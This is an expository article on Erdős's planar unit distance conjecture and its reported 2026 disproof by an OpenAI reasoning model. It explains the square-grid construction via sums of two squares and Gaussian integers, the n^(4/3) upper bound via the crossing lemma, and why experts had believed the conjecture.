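# How an OpenAI Model Disproved Erdős's 80-Year-Old Unit Distance Conjecture

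## The question, the conjecture and the result of May 2026

The planar unit distance problem is a question in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of finitely many points, lines and shapes. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. Most people who worked on the problem came to agree with him, but for eighty years nobody could prove the conjecture.

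The conjecture is false. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved it. The proof constructs sets of points using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers and the fractions. Few people had expected this field to bear on distances in the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

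### Small cases

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine points as an example. Placed one unit apart in a row, they form 8 pairs at distance 1, and in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing they form 12. In general, a row of n points gives n − 1 unit distances and a square grid gives about 2n, because a typical grid point has four neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

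Nine points can have more pairs at distance 1 than either. The construction uses two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, one turned slightly from the other. Placing a copy of the first triangle at each corner of the second gives nine points. Each point is at distance 1 from four others: two in its own copy and the matching point in each of the other two copies. Since 9 × 4 counts every pair twice, there are 9 × 4 / 2 = 18 pairs.

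Mathematicians write u(n) for the largest number of unit distances that n points can have, and u(9) is indeed 18. MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem* gives the values from n = 1 onwards as 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14, 18, 20. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, so all three pairs count. With four points the best arrangement is two triangles that share a side, and the sixth pair is too far apart. Seven points do best as a regular hexagon with its centre, which has six sides and six spokes. (The choice of 1 as the distance is only a convention. Enlarging or shrinking the whole picture turns any distance into 1, so the question is really how often any single distance can repeat.)

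MathWorld lists exact values of u(n) only up to n = 21, where u(n) is 57. There is no formula for the rest, so mathematicians ask the coarser question of how fast u(n) grows.

### How to compare rates of growth

If a count grows like n^a, its exponent is a. Doubling n then multiplies the count by 2^a, so a count with exponent 1 doubles and a count with exponent 2 quadruples. Constant factors don't affect the exponent, so n − 1, 2n and 500n all have exponent 1. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n points, a count with exponent 2, so the exponent of u(n) is at most 2. The row of points shows that it is at least 1.

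In "big O" notation, u(n) = O(n^a) means that for some constant C, u(n) is at most C times n^a for every large enough n. The term o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. The claim that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)) therefore allows the exponent to exceed 1 at every n, as long as the excess tends to 0. Equivalently, for every positive ε, however small, u(n) is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

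The conjecture uses the exponent 1+o(1) rather than exactly 1 because a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than exponent 1 at every size. Erdős shrank the grid so that distance 1 joins points many steps apart, and found at least n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances, where c is some positive constant. Here log log n, the natural logarithm applied twice, tends to infinity very slowly. It is about 2.6 when n is a million and only 5.4 when n is 10^100. Since c/log log n tends to 0, Erdős's lower bound is of the form n^(1+o(1)).

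Compare this with n^1.014, the growth that Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, obtained by sharpening the model's construction. At first sight n^1.014 looks like the weaker of the two. For any number of points that a person could draw, it is. With c set to 1 for illustration, the grid formula at a million points comes to about 193 unit distances per point, and n^1.014 comes to 1.2 per point. But the exponent 1.014 stays where it is, while the grid's exponent keeps falling:

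| Number of points n | Grid exponent, 1 + 1/log log n |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1.381 |
| 10^100 | 1.184 |
| 1 followed by a million zeros | 1.068 |
| 1 followed by 10^30 zeros | 1.0143 |
| 1 followed by 10^31 zeros | 1.0138 |
| 1 followed by 10^100 zeros | 1.0043 |

The two formulas are equal when n has roughly 4.6 × 10^30 digits. With a smaller constant, c = 0.7, they are equal when n has about 2 × 10^21 digits, which is still too large to be of practical use. Beyond the crossing, n^1.014 is larger, and its ratio to the other formula grows without limit.

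These formulas give the number of unit distances that two constructions guarantee, with constant factors left out. They don't give an arrangement of a million points. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of the OpenAI researchers who verified the proof, told Scientific American that the new arrangements are too difficult to draw on paper even for a small number of dots. The conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without bound. Once there are enough points, an exponent that exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, however small, gives more unit distances than an exponent that shrinks toward 1.

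### What Erdős conjectured, and what he offered for an answer

The unit distance problem goes back to Erdős's three-page article *On sets of distances of n points*, in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. The article begins with a related question, the distinct distances problem of how few different distances n points can determine. Erdős admitted that he had tried for many years to improve the bounds he gave for it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz have since solved it almost completely. The unit distance problem, which the model was working on, comes second in the article.

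Erdős stated the conjecture in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), so its exponent tends to 1 as n grows. The stronger form is that u(n) is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C, so other arrangements can improve on the square grid only by increasing the constant. Disproving the weaker form also disproves the stronger one, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, arrangements with n^(1+1/√(log log n)) unit distances would disprove only the stronger form, because they would eventually exceed its bound for every C but their exponent would still tend to 1.

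Sources disagree about which form came first. Swanepoel and Valtr attribute the weaker form to an earlier paper and the stronger one to many later papers, but OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which contains the model's proof, traces the stronger form to 1946. The disagreement doesn't affect the result, since the new theorem refutes both forms.

Erdős kept returning to the problem. It is number 90 on erdosproblems.com, an online catalogue of his problems edited by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, and its entry had 14 references when Bloom wrote about it in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. Bloom treats the prize money as a rough measure of how much Erdős cared about a question. He writes that Erdős first offered money for this one in 1982, promising $300 for a proof or disproof of the upper bound n^(1+o(1)). The $500 figure seems to have first appeared in print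 in 1995. The sum may have dropped in between. A January 2026 copy of the catalogue entry, on the site *Open-access mathematical research insights*, lists a $250 offer in two papers that appear from their labels to date from 1983 and 1985.

There is some confusion about what the $500 was for. MathWorld describes it as a prize for proving an upper bound that matches the grid construction, so a disproof would not qualify. Bloom thinks Erdős made it quite clear in 1995 that either a proof or a disproof would qualify, and so counts this as a $500 problem that an AI has solved.

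The problem had a high reputation even though the sums are small. On 16 April 2026 Bloom published a list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems", partly to answer people who had concluded from earlier AI successes that all of Erdős's questions were trivial and that nobody had bothered with them. The unit distance problem was the only entry from discrete geometry. Bloom expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

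### What the model proved

The theorem in OpenAI's paper is that there is a fixed number δ greater than 0 such that u(n) is at least n^(1+δ) for infinitely many values of n. The function written u(n) here is ν(n) in the paper.

The theorem contradicts the conjecture because δ is fixed. Suppose the stronger form of the conjecture were true with some constant C, however large. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards 0, so it eventually stays below δ, and the conjectured upper bound is then less than n^(1+δ). But the theorem gives arbitrarily large values of n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. So no constant C works. The same argument disproves the weaker form, with o(1) in place of C/log log n.

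In a set of n points with n^(1+δ) unit distances, each point has on average 2n^δ others at distance 1 from it. Under the conjecture, this average had to grow more slowly than every fixed positive power of n, even the hundredth or the millionth root. In the new sets, it grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n.

The result holds for infinitely many values of n, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, since that was a claim about every sufficiently large n. It left open what happens at the other values. According to MathWorld, Lee, Pohoata and Zhu closed that gap in July 2026 by constructing sets that beat the conjectured growth for every number of points, up to a constant factor.

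The model also proved more than OpenAI had asked for. Its prompt concerned only the stronger form, and an arrangement whose exponent exceeded the grid's by a vanishing amount, like the one with the square root above, would have been enough to disprove it. The model proved a fixed gain in the exponent instead. The original proof doesn't give a value for δ; the value 0.014 is Sawin's.

The conjecture is settled, but Erdős's underlying question of how fast u(n) grows is still open. One way to pose it is to ask for a single exponent, the greatest lower bound of all α for which u(n) = O(n^α). Erdős thought this exponent was 1. Sawin's theorem shows that it is at least 1.014, and the best known upper bound, 4/3, dates from 1984. The online page *Erdős unit distance exponent* has a table of proved and claimed results.

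That is a wide gap, and the model's proof does not improve the upper bound. Nor does it show that the new arrangements are the best possible. For this reason, *Non-coplanar unit distances*, a post on the blog 11011110, calls reports that language models have killed the problem "greatly exaggerated". That seems right, but it doesn't diminish the disproof, which refuted a belief most people in the field had been trying to prove.

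### The date, and two results from July

OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026. The model had produced it about two weeks earlier, Scientific American reported on 21 May. Some later coverage makes the result look more recent than it is. For example, *Sztuczna inteligencja rozwiązała problem matematyczny* (Kowal, 2026) still presented it as news on the Polish site CHIP on 18 July.

Two results from July are easy to mistake for this one, though neither concerns points at distance 1. On 10 July OpenAI released a proof by its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra of the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* explains it as the claim that, in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician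 at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. That conjecture dates in its current form from 1939 and, as Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes, concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed.

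## Erdős's square grid construction

Erdős's lower bound takes up one sentence of his 1946 article. He took the points with whole-number coordinates in a square and appealed to "well known theorems" on the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of two squares. He added in a footnote that the proof depends on the distribution of the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The steps he left out matter here because the model's proof generalises them.

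### From distances to sums of two squares

The construction starts with a square grid of spacing 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving a steps across and b steps up from a grid point leads to a point at distance √(a² + b²). So a point far from the edge has one neighbour at distance √m for every integer solution of a² + b² = m. Solutions that differ in order or sign, such as (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, 2), count separately because they lead to different neighbours. The equation has four solutions for m = 1 and eight for m = 5.

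Dividing all coordinates by √m turns every distance √m into a unit distance, so the task is to find an m with many solutions. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of m = 25, which has 12 solutions: four along the axes, such as (5, 0), and eight versions of (3, 4). In a grid of spacing 1/5, a typical point has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four.

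To find numbers with many solutions, we can start with the primes. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so a sum of two squares never leaves remainder 3. This rules out primes like 3, 7 and 11. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 is a sum of two squares in exactly one way, apart from order and signs: 5 = 1² + 2², 13 = 2² + 3², 17 = 1² + 4².

One way isn't many, but the ways multiply when the primes do. The reason is the Brahmagupta–Fibonacci identity, which writes a product of two sums of two squares as a sum of two squares twice over:

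(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² = (ac + bd)² + (ad − bc)²

Since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², their product 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Counting order and signs, a² + b² = 65 has 16 integer solutions, compared with eight each for 5 and 13. In general, if m is a product of k different primes that all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, then a² + b² = m has exactly 4·2^k integer solutions, so each new prime doubles the number.

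The primes have to be different. The power 5^k has only 4(k + 1) solutions, so each extra factor of 5 adds just four, and the total soon falls far below what the same number of different primes would give.

### The example of 1105

The product of the three smallest suitable primes is 5·13·17 = 1105, so there should be 4·2³ = 32 solutions. There are:

1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

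Each of these four sums gives eight solutions, from two orders and four choices of sign.

In a grid of 100 × 100 points, not every point has all 32 neighbours, because some of them would lie outside. To count the pairs, fix a displacement, say 4 across and 33 up. The starting point can be in any of the first 96 columns and any of the first 67 rows, so 96·67 = 6,432 pairs have this displacement. The eight versions of (4, 33) consist of four displacements and their opposites, and a displacement and its opposite describe the same pairs. So each of the four sums contributes four times its product, and the total is

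4 × (96·67 + 91·68 + 88·69 + 77·76) = 4 × (6,432 + 6,188 + 6,072 + 5,852) = 98,176.

The same grid has 2 × 9,900 = 19,800 pairs of points at distance 1, since each of its 100 rows contains 99 horizontal pairs and there are as many vertical pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105, about 33.2, therefore gives almost five times as many unit distances with the same number of points.

It would have been eight times as many if the grid had no edge, since 32 is eight times 4. The loss grows with m, as the same count for other products of primes makes clear:

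| m | Solutions of a² + b² = m | Pairs at distance √m, 100 × 100 grid | Pairs at distance √m, 1000 × 1000 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 | 1,998,000 |
| 5 | 8 | 38,808 | 3,988,008 |
| 5·13 = 65 | 16 | 72,144 | 7,920,144 |
| 5·13·17 = 1105 | 32 | 98,176 | 15,333,376 |
| 5·13·17·29 = 32,045 | 64 | 0 | 25,063,376 |

The smaller grid has no pairs at distance √32,045, because that distance is about 179 and the grid's diagonal is only 140. The larger grid is big enough for that distance, so including the fourth prime increases the number of pairs.

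The grid's edge reduces the count even in OpenAI's illustration. According to Understanding AI, the picture accompanying the announcement uses m = 65 on a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 912 unit distances. With m = 25, the same grid would have 976, although 25 can be written as a sum of two squares in fewer ways.

### Where log log n comes from

For a general bound, both the grid and the number of primes have to grow, and m has to stay small enough that the grid's edge doesn't matter. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, an online write-up of the argument, starts with n points, sets L to √n rounded down, and uses an L × L grid with m no larger than L²/100.

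Every displacement of length √m then goes at most L/10 steps in either direction. Its possible starting points fill a rectangle whose sides are at least 9L/10, which is at least 81% of the grid. There are 4·2^k displacements, and each pair belongs to two of them, so the grid has at least

½ × 4·2^k × 0.81L² = 1.62 × 2^k × L²

pairs at distance √m. Since L² is close to n, that is roughly 2^k pairs for each point, up to a constant factor. If n isn't a perfect square, the leftover points can go anywhere else in the plane, because extra points never destroy a unit distance. The bound therefore holds for every large n.

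It remains to see how many primes fit into m. To get as many as possible, take the k smallest primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. About half of all primes are of this kind, and the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions puts the k-th of them at about 2k log k, where log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 2k log k is log k plus terms that grow much more slowly. Adding up the logarithms of all k primes gives

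log m ≈ k log k.

Now m may be as large as a fixed fraction of n, so k log k can be about as large as log n. This makes log k roughly log log n, and so

k ≈ log n / log log n.

2^k equals e^(k log 2), which is about n^(log 2 / log log n). Multiplying by the number of points, n, gives the bound n^(1+c/log log n).

The constant c can be arbitrarily close to log 2 (about 0.693), according to *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new. With c = log 2, the formula gives about 38 unit distances per point for a million points. The 1000 × 1000 grid in the table has 25, so the formula roughly indicates the size of the gain but doesn't give an exact count.

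The gain fades as the primes get larger. Bringing in a new prime p doubles the number of neighbours, but it also multiplies m by p, so the grid needs about p times as many points. If every prime had the same size p, the number of neighbours would grow like n^(log 2 / log p), a fixed power of n. For p = 5 that power would be 0.43, which is more than the known upper bound of n^(4/3) on unit distances allows. But 5 yields its doubling only once, so the construction also needs larger primes. The power falls to 0.27 for 13, 0.05 for a prime near a million, and 0.003 for a prime near 10^100. The largest prime in the construction is of the order of log n, so its logarithm is about log log n, which is where the log log n in Erdős's exponent comes from.

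A cleverer choice of m cannot do better in the square grid. Erdős and Guy, in *Distinct Distances between Lattice Points*, recall that m can be written as a sum of two squares in at most as many ways as it has divisors (ignoring signs, which add at most a factor of 4). By a theorem of Wigert, m has fewer than m^(c/log log m) divisors for some constant c. Squared distances in a √n × √n grid are less than 2n, so no distance occurs more than n^(1+C/log log n) times, for some constant C.

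This growth is slow, but it is faster than what one gets by choosing unit vectors without any arithmetic. The model tried that approach in a passage of its chain of thought, the text it wrote while working on the problem, which OpenAI published in abridged form. The construction takes d unit vectors in general directions and forms all 2^d sums of some of them. Any two sums that differ by a single vector are at distance 1, so n = 2^d points have d·2^(d−1) unit distances, or ½·n·log₂ n. This is described there as "cute, but much weaker than the lattice lower bound". With d = 20, slightly more than a million points have 10 unit distances per point, compared with 25 in the grid.

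In the arrangement of sums, adding a direction means adding a vector, which doubles the number of points. But the grid's displacements are all whole-number combinations of the same two steps, one across and one up, so a great many directions can share the same points.

### The same construction in Gaussian integers

The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Plotted in the plane, with a across and b up, they form the square grid. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, its mirror image in the horizontal axis, and

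(a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b².

The right-hand side is the squared distance of a + bi from 0. Writing m as a sum of two squares is therefore the same as factoring m into a Gaussian integer and its conjugate.

Some ordinary primes stop being prime in this larger system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). An odd prime splits in this way exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.

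Now choose one factor from each of these three pairs and multiply. Choosing the plus sign every time gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) = 9 + 32i, a Gaussian integer at distance √1105 from 0. The eight possible choices give

9 ± 32i, 23 ± 24i, 31 ± 12i and 33 ± 4i,

which are the four sums of squares from before. Multiplying by 1, −1, i or −i turns a number through some multiple of a right angle without changing its length, and this takes the count from 8 to 32.

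In *Using the subspace theorem to bound unit distances*, Schwartz (2012) follows the mathematician Jiří Matoušek's account of the grid and uses such products to describe all the solutions of a² + b² = m. Gaussian integers factor into primes in only one way, apart from order and factors of −1, i and −i, so different choices give different products. With k primes there are 4·2^k products, which is the known number of solutions, so the products give every solution. Complex multiplication also explains the Brahmagupta–Fibonacci identity, which is that multiplication written out in coordinates.

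Rescaling the grid means dividing by √1105, which is neither a Gaussian integer nor a quotient of Gaussian integers. Dividing by one of the 32 Gaussian integers of length √1105 works just as well, because it shrinks the grid by the same factor and also rotates it, and the rotation preserves distances.

Take the product of the three factors with minus signs, (2 − i)(3 − 2i)(4 − i) = 9 − 32i, as the divisor. Where a displacement has the factor 2 − i, that factor cancels. Where it has 2 + i instead, what remains is

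(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (2 + i)²/5 = (3 + 4i)/5.

This number has absolute value 1, meaning it lies at distance 1 from 0, because 2 + i and 2 − i are mirror images and have the same length. The other two primes give (5 + 12i)/13 and (15 + 8i)/17 in the same way. (These three fractions correspond to the right triangles with sides 3, 4, 5; 5, 12, 13; and 8, 15, 17.) Each of the 32 displacements becomes a product of some of these three fractions, possibly none, times 1, −1, i or −i. All 32 have absolute value 1 and can be written with the denominator 1105.

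So Erdős's construction consists of finding many numbers of absolute value 1 with a common denominator, then taking a patch of a grid in which those numbers occur as differences between points. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers writes that it is very natural to think of the grid points as Gaussian integers, and that this provides an algebraic structure that can be generalised. The same paper presents the grid as one application of the lemma that the new proof uses to obtain its numbers of absolute value 1.

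A prime splits into at most two factors in the Gaussian integers, so it provides one doubling, and each further doubling needs another, usually larger, prime. The model's proof avoids this limit by using number fields of increasingly high degree, where a fixed set of primes splits into more and more factors.

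## Upper bounds and the case for the conjecture

An upper bound on u(n) has to hold for every arrangement of n points. Erdős proved the first such bound in the same 1946 article, using the elementary fact that two different circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points.

### Erdős's bound of n^(3/2)

Two points are neighbours if they are at distance 1. The neighbours of a point p all lie on the unit circle centred at p. A common neighbour of p and q lies on both of their circles, so p and q have at most two common neighbours.

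Now count the cases in which some point x is a common neighbour of a pair p, q. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most n(n − 1) cases. The same cases can be counted from the side of x: if x has d neighbours, they form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. If every point has d neighbours, this gives

n · d(d − 1)/2 ≤ n(n − 1), or d(d − 1) ≤ 2(n − 1),

so d is at most about √(2n). (If the points have different numbers of neighbours, the inequality still holds for the average, because spreading the numbers out only increases the total on the left.) The number of unit distances is nd/2, which is therefore at most about n^(3/2)/√2.

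For nine points, the inequality is d(d − 1) ≤ 16, so the average d is at most 4.53. This allows up to 20 unit distances, while the true maximum is 18. The bound is much looser for large n. For a million points, it allows about 707 million unit distances, but the best grid in the table above has 25 million.

This proof uses very little geometry. Morrison's *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound* points out that the Kővári–Sós–Turán theorem of graph theory gives the same bound, of order n^(3/2), on the number of links in any network where no two points have three common neighbours. Some of these networks do have that many links. One example uses a finite projective plane, which is a finite system of points and lines where any two points share exactly one line. The network links each point to the lines through it. To get an exponent below 3/2, a proof therefore has to use the fact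 that the points and circles lie in an ordinary plane.

### The exponent 4/3

József Beck and Joel Spencer were the first to find an exponent smaller than 3/2. In 1984 Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to 4/3, where it has remained.

They worked with incidences, meaning cases of a point lying on a curve. With a unit circle centered at each of the n points, every unit distance produces two incidences, since each point of the pair lies on the other's circle. Szemerédi and Trotter had already shown that n points and n lines have at most a constant times n^(4/3) incidences, and the 1984 paper obtained the same exponent for unit circles.

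László Székely later found a much shorter proof, which treats the circles as a drawing of a graph. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. Székely estimated the number of crossings between edges in two ways. Two circles cross at most twice, which limits the total number of crossings, but a graph with many edges must have many crossings.

Ajtai, Chvátal, Newborn and Szemerédi, and independently Leighton, proved the crossing lemma. It applies to simple graphs, which have no edge from a vertex to itself and at most one edge between any two vertices. If such a graph has n vertices and e ≥ 4n edges, every drawing of it in the plane has at least e³/(64n²) crossings.

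The proof of the lemma starts from Euler's formula, which implies that a simple graph without crossings has at most 3n edges. If a drawing has X crossings, removing one edge at each of them leaves a drawing with none. So e − X is at most 3n, and

X ≥ e − 3n.

This is weak when e is large, but random sampling strengthens it. Choose the drawing with the fewest crossings. In such a drawing, edges that share an endpoint never cross, so each crossing involves four different vertices. Keep each vertex with probability p, independently of the others, and keep an edge only if both its endpoints survive. On average pn vertices, p²e edges and p⁴X crossings remain. Applying the weak inequality to the surviving graph and averaging gives

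p⁴X ≥ p²e − 3pn.

With p = 4n/e, which is at most 1 because e is at least 4n, this becomes X ≥ e³/(64n²).

Now take n points with u unit distances and draw the n unit circles, which have 2u incidences with the points. The points on a circle cut it into arcs, and these arcs will be the edges. Some care is necessary to make the graph simple:

- A circle with one point on it would give an edge from that point to itself, and a circle with two would give two edges between the same pair. Discard all circles with at most two points. This loses at most 2n incidences.
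- A remaining circle with k points has k arcs, so there are at least 2u − 2n arcs in total.
- At most two unit circles pass through any two given points, so at most two arcs join the same pair. Keep one of them. At least u − n edges remain.

Two circles meet at most twice and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of circles, so the drawing has fewer than n² crossings. If e is less than 4n, then u is less than 5n and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise the crossing lemma gives

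e³/(64n²) < n², and so e < 4n^(4/3).

Since e is at least u − n, it follows that u < 4n^(4/3) + n. For a million points, the bound is 401 million, down from 707 million.

Later work has reduced the constant factor. *Improved constant factor for the unit distance problem* (Ágoston and Pálvölgyi, 2020) uses a sharper crossing lemma due to Ackerman, with 29 in place of 64 when e is at least 6.95n. In the proof above, that change alone would reduce the factor from 4 to about 3.1 but leave the exponent unchanged.

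### Why the bound stuck

Székely's argument uses only two properties of unit circles: any two meet at most twice, and at most two pass through any two given points. Many other curves have the same properties, and for some of them 4/3 is the correct exponent.

Some such curves come from other ways of measuring length. A norm assigns a length to every vector so that scaling a vector scales its length, and no detour is shorter than the direct route. Its unit circle, the set of vectors of length 1, can be any closed convex curve that is symmetric about the origin. If that curve contains a straight segment, the problem becomes trivial. For example, the unit circle is a square if the length of (x, y) is the larger of |x| and |y|. If half of the points lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the other half on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1), then every point of one half is at distance 1 from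 every point of the other, which gives n²/4 unit distances.

The interesting norms are the strictly convex ones, whose unit circles have no straight segments. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (*Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, 2023) note that the known proofs extend to all such norms in the plane and give an upper bound of O(n^(4/3)) unit distances. They also cite a strictly convex norm, constructed by Pavel Valtr, for which every n has a set of n points with at least a constant times n^(4/3) unit distances.

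Terence Tao gives a simpler example on his blog, What's new. He replaces the unit circle with the parabola y = x², so that two points count as a pair when the step from one to the other has the form (s, s²). Two shifted copies of a parabola meet at most once, so Székely's proof still applies. In a grid n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high, the step (s, s²) with s up to half the width goes at most a quarter of the way up, so it connects a fixed share of the points to other grid points. There are about n^(1/3) such steps, which gives about n^(4/3) pairs.

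With 1,000 points in a grid 10 wide and 100 high, the steps (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on up to (9, 81) give

9·99 + 8·96 + 7·91 + 6·84 + 5·75 + 4·64 + 3·51 + 2·36 + 1·19 = 3,675

pairs, and their mirror images (−1, 1), (−2, 4) and so on give as many again. The total of 7,350 is not far below 1,000^(4/3) = 10,000. A million points arranged in this way have about 82 million pairs. (A parabola isn't the unit circle of a norm, but the arcs y = 1 − x² and y = x² − 1 together form one, and a similar grid works for it.)

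A parabola passes through a grid point at every whole number s, whereas the number of square-grid points on a circle is limited by the number of divisors of its squared radius. The crossing argument doesn't use that difference. Tao concludes that any improvement on 4/3 would have to use a property of the circle that the parabola lacks, and he considers this extremely difficult.

*An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes Senger's attempt from 2015 to 2021 to find such a property. Senger assumed that some sets do have about n^(4/3) unit distances and worked backwards through Székely's proof. About n^(4/3) edges must then share about n² crossings, and nearly every edge must have about n^(2/3) of them. If an edge runs from q to r along the circle around p, the unit circle around another point x crosses it when x is within distance 1 of one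 endpoint but not the other. Such points lie in two thin crescents between the circles around q and r, so the crescents must contain about n^(2/3) points. Senger chose q and r as close together as possible to make the crescents as thin as possible, and hoped to reach a contradiction by showing that the crowding inside forced another pair to be even closer, but could not complete the argument. Senger gave up after Nets Katz and Olivine Silier obtained what looked like much stronger structural results, and released the notes a week after the disproof because of the new interest in the problem.

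So far, the disproof has not led to a better upper bound. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (June 2026) and Tao's post from early July both still give the best general bound as O(n^(4/3)).

### Decades without a better construction

From 1984 until May 2026, the proved bounds allowed any exponent from 1 to 4/3, and experts favored 1 for other reasons.

The simplest evidence for the conjecture was that nobody had found a better construction than the square grid. In the companion paper he wrote with colleagues, Noga Alon says that probably every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom suggests in the same paper that Erdős grew more confident as the decades passed without one. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people had looked for a better construction, and Bloom thinks most of the effort probably went into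 proving the upper bound instead.

The conjecture had also been proved in special cases. If the points are the corners of a convex polygon, the number of unit distances is at most of order n log n. Another theorem covers arrangements whose unit vectors, written as complex numbers, are all products of a small number of basic ones. For every positive ε there is a constant c such that, if c·log n basic vectors are enough, the arrangement has at most n^(1+ε) unit distances. Erdős's grid meets this condition because it needs only about log n/log log n basic vectors, one for each prime.

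These results supported the conjecture for arrangements resembling the known ones. But a sceptic could also use the second theorem to narrow the search for a counterexample, which would need unit vectors built from a larger number of basic vectors than the grid uses.

### The distinct distances problem

In 1946 Erdős also asked how few different distances n points can determine, and this question gave another reason to believe the conjecture. The square grid does well here too, because its squared distances are sums of two squares, which are scarce. A grid of n points therefore has only on the order of n/√(log n) different distances.

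Erdős's lower bound was of order √n. Chung, Szemerédi and Trotter list the improvements that followed: n^(2/3) by Moser in 1952, n^(5/7) by Chung in 1984, a slight improvement by Beck, and then their own n^(4/5), up to a power of log n. The methods in use before Guth and Katz could not have got past n^(8/9), according to Bill Gasarch's blog post *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Guth and Katz introduced new methods and proved that n points always determine at least a constant times n/log n distances, which is within a factor of order √(log n) of the number the grid determines.

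The unit distance conjecture would have implied nearly the same thing. By rescaling, no distance can occur more than u(n) times. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to account for, there must be at least n(n − 1)/(2u(n)) different distances. If u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), this is at least n^(1−o(1)). (The proved bound of n^(4/3) gives only n^(2/3), which Moser already had.)

The conjecture therefore implied another major conjecture, which has since been proved. Timothy Gowers admits in the companion paper that this convinced him the stronger conjecture would probably be proved eventually too.

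The result of Guth and Katz ruled out one way the conjecture could have been false. If some set of n points had only n^0.9 distinct distances, some distance would occur at least about n^1.1 times, and the conjecture would fail. But this is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the number of distinct distances determines only how often distances repeat on average, and one distance can be far more common than the rest without much effect on the average. Even n^(4/3) unit distances among a million points would be only 100 million of the 500 billion pairs, or 0.02%.

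The proof by Guth and Katz doesn't give a better bound for a single distance either. They show that at most a constant times n³ log n quadruples of points (a, b, c, d) have the distance from a to b equal to the distance from c to d. A distance that occurs u times contributes about 4u² such quadruples, so u is at most on the order of n^(3/2)·√(log n), which is slightly worse than Erdős's 1946 bound.

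### Typical norms

The most recent evidence for the conjecture again came from norms, and OpenAI cites two such results in its announcement. Jiří Matoušek proved in 2011 that for most norms in the plane, n points have at most a constant times n log n log log n unit distances. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann improved this bound to n log₂ n, and to (d/2)·n log₂ n in d dimensions. They also showed that every norm in the plane allows almost half of n log₂ n unit distances, so the planar bound is close to the best possible. Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* gives their theorem as part of the reason the conjecture was widely believed.

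"Most" here means that the theorem holds for all norms outside some meagre set, which is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Each norm corresponds to a symmetric convex shape, and a standard distance between these shapes determines how close two norms are. A set of norms is nowhere dense if every open region in the space of norms contains a smaller open region with no member of the set. The fractions form a meagre set on the number line, because there are countably many of them and each is a single point. Many of the numbers people care about are fractions, so a result about most numbers needn't apply to them.

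The ordinary Euclidean norm was known to be an exception. For a typical norm, n points have at most n log₂ n unit distances, which is 19.9 million for a million points. Under the Euclidean norm, a suitably scaled 1000 × 1000 square grid has 25 million, and the gap widens as n grows.

In four dimensions, a typical norm allows at most 2n log₂ n unit distances among n points, but the Euclidean norm allows n²/4. Half of the points can go on the circle x² + y² = 1/2 in the first two coordinates, and half on the circle z² + w² = 1/2 in the other two. The squared distance between a point on one circle and a point on the other is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so all n²/4 such pairs are at unit distance.

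Colouring the plane is another example. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann proved that, for most planar norms, four colours are enough to ensure that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians already knew that ordinary distance requires at least five. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by another internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that five aren't enough.

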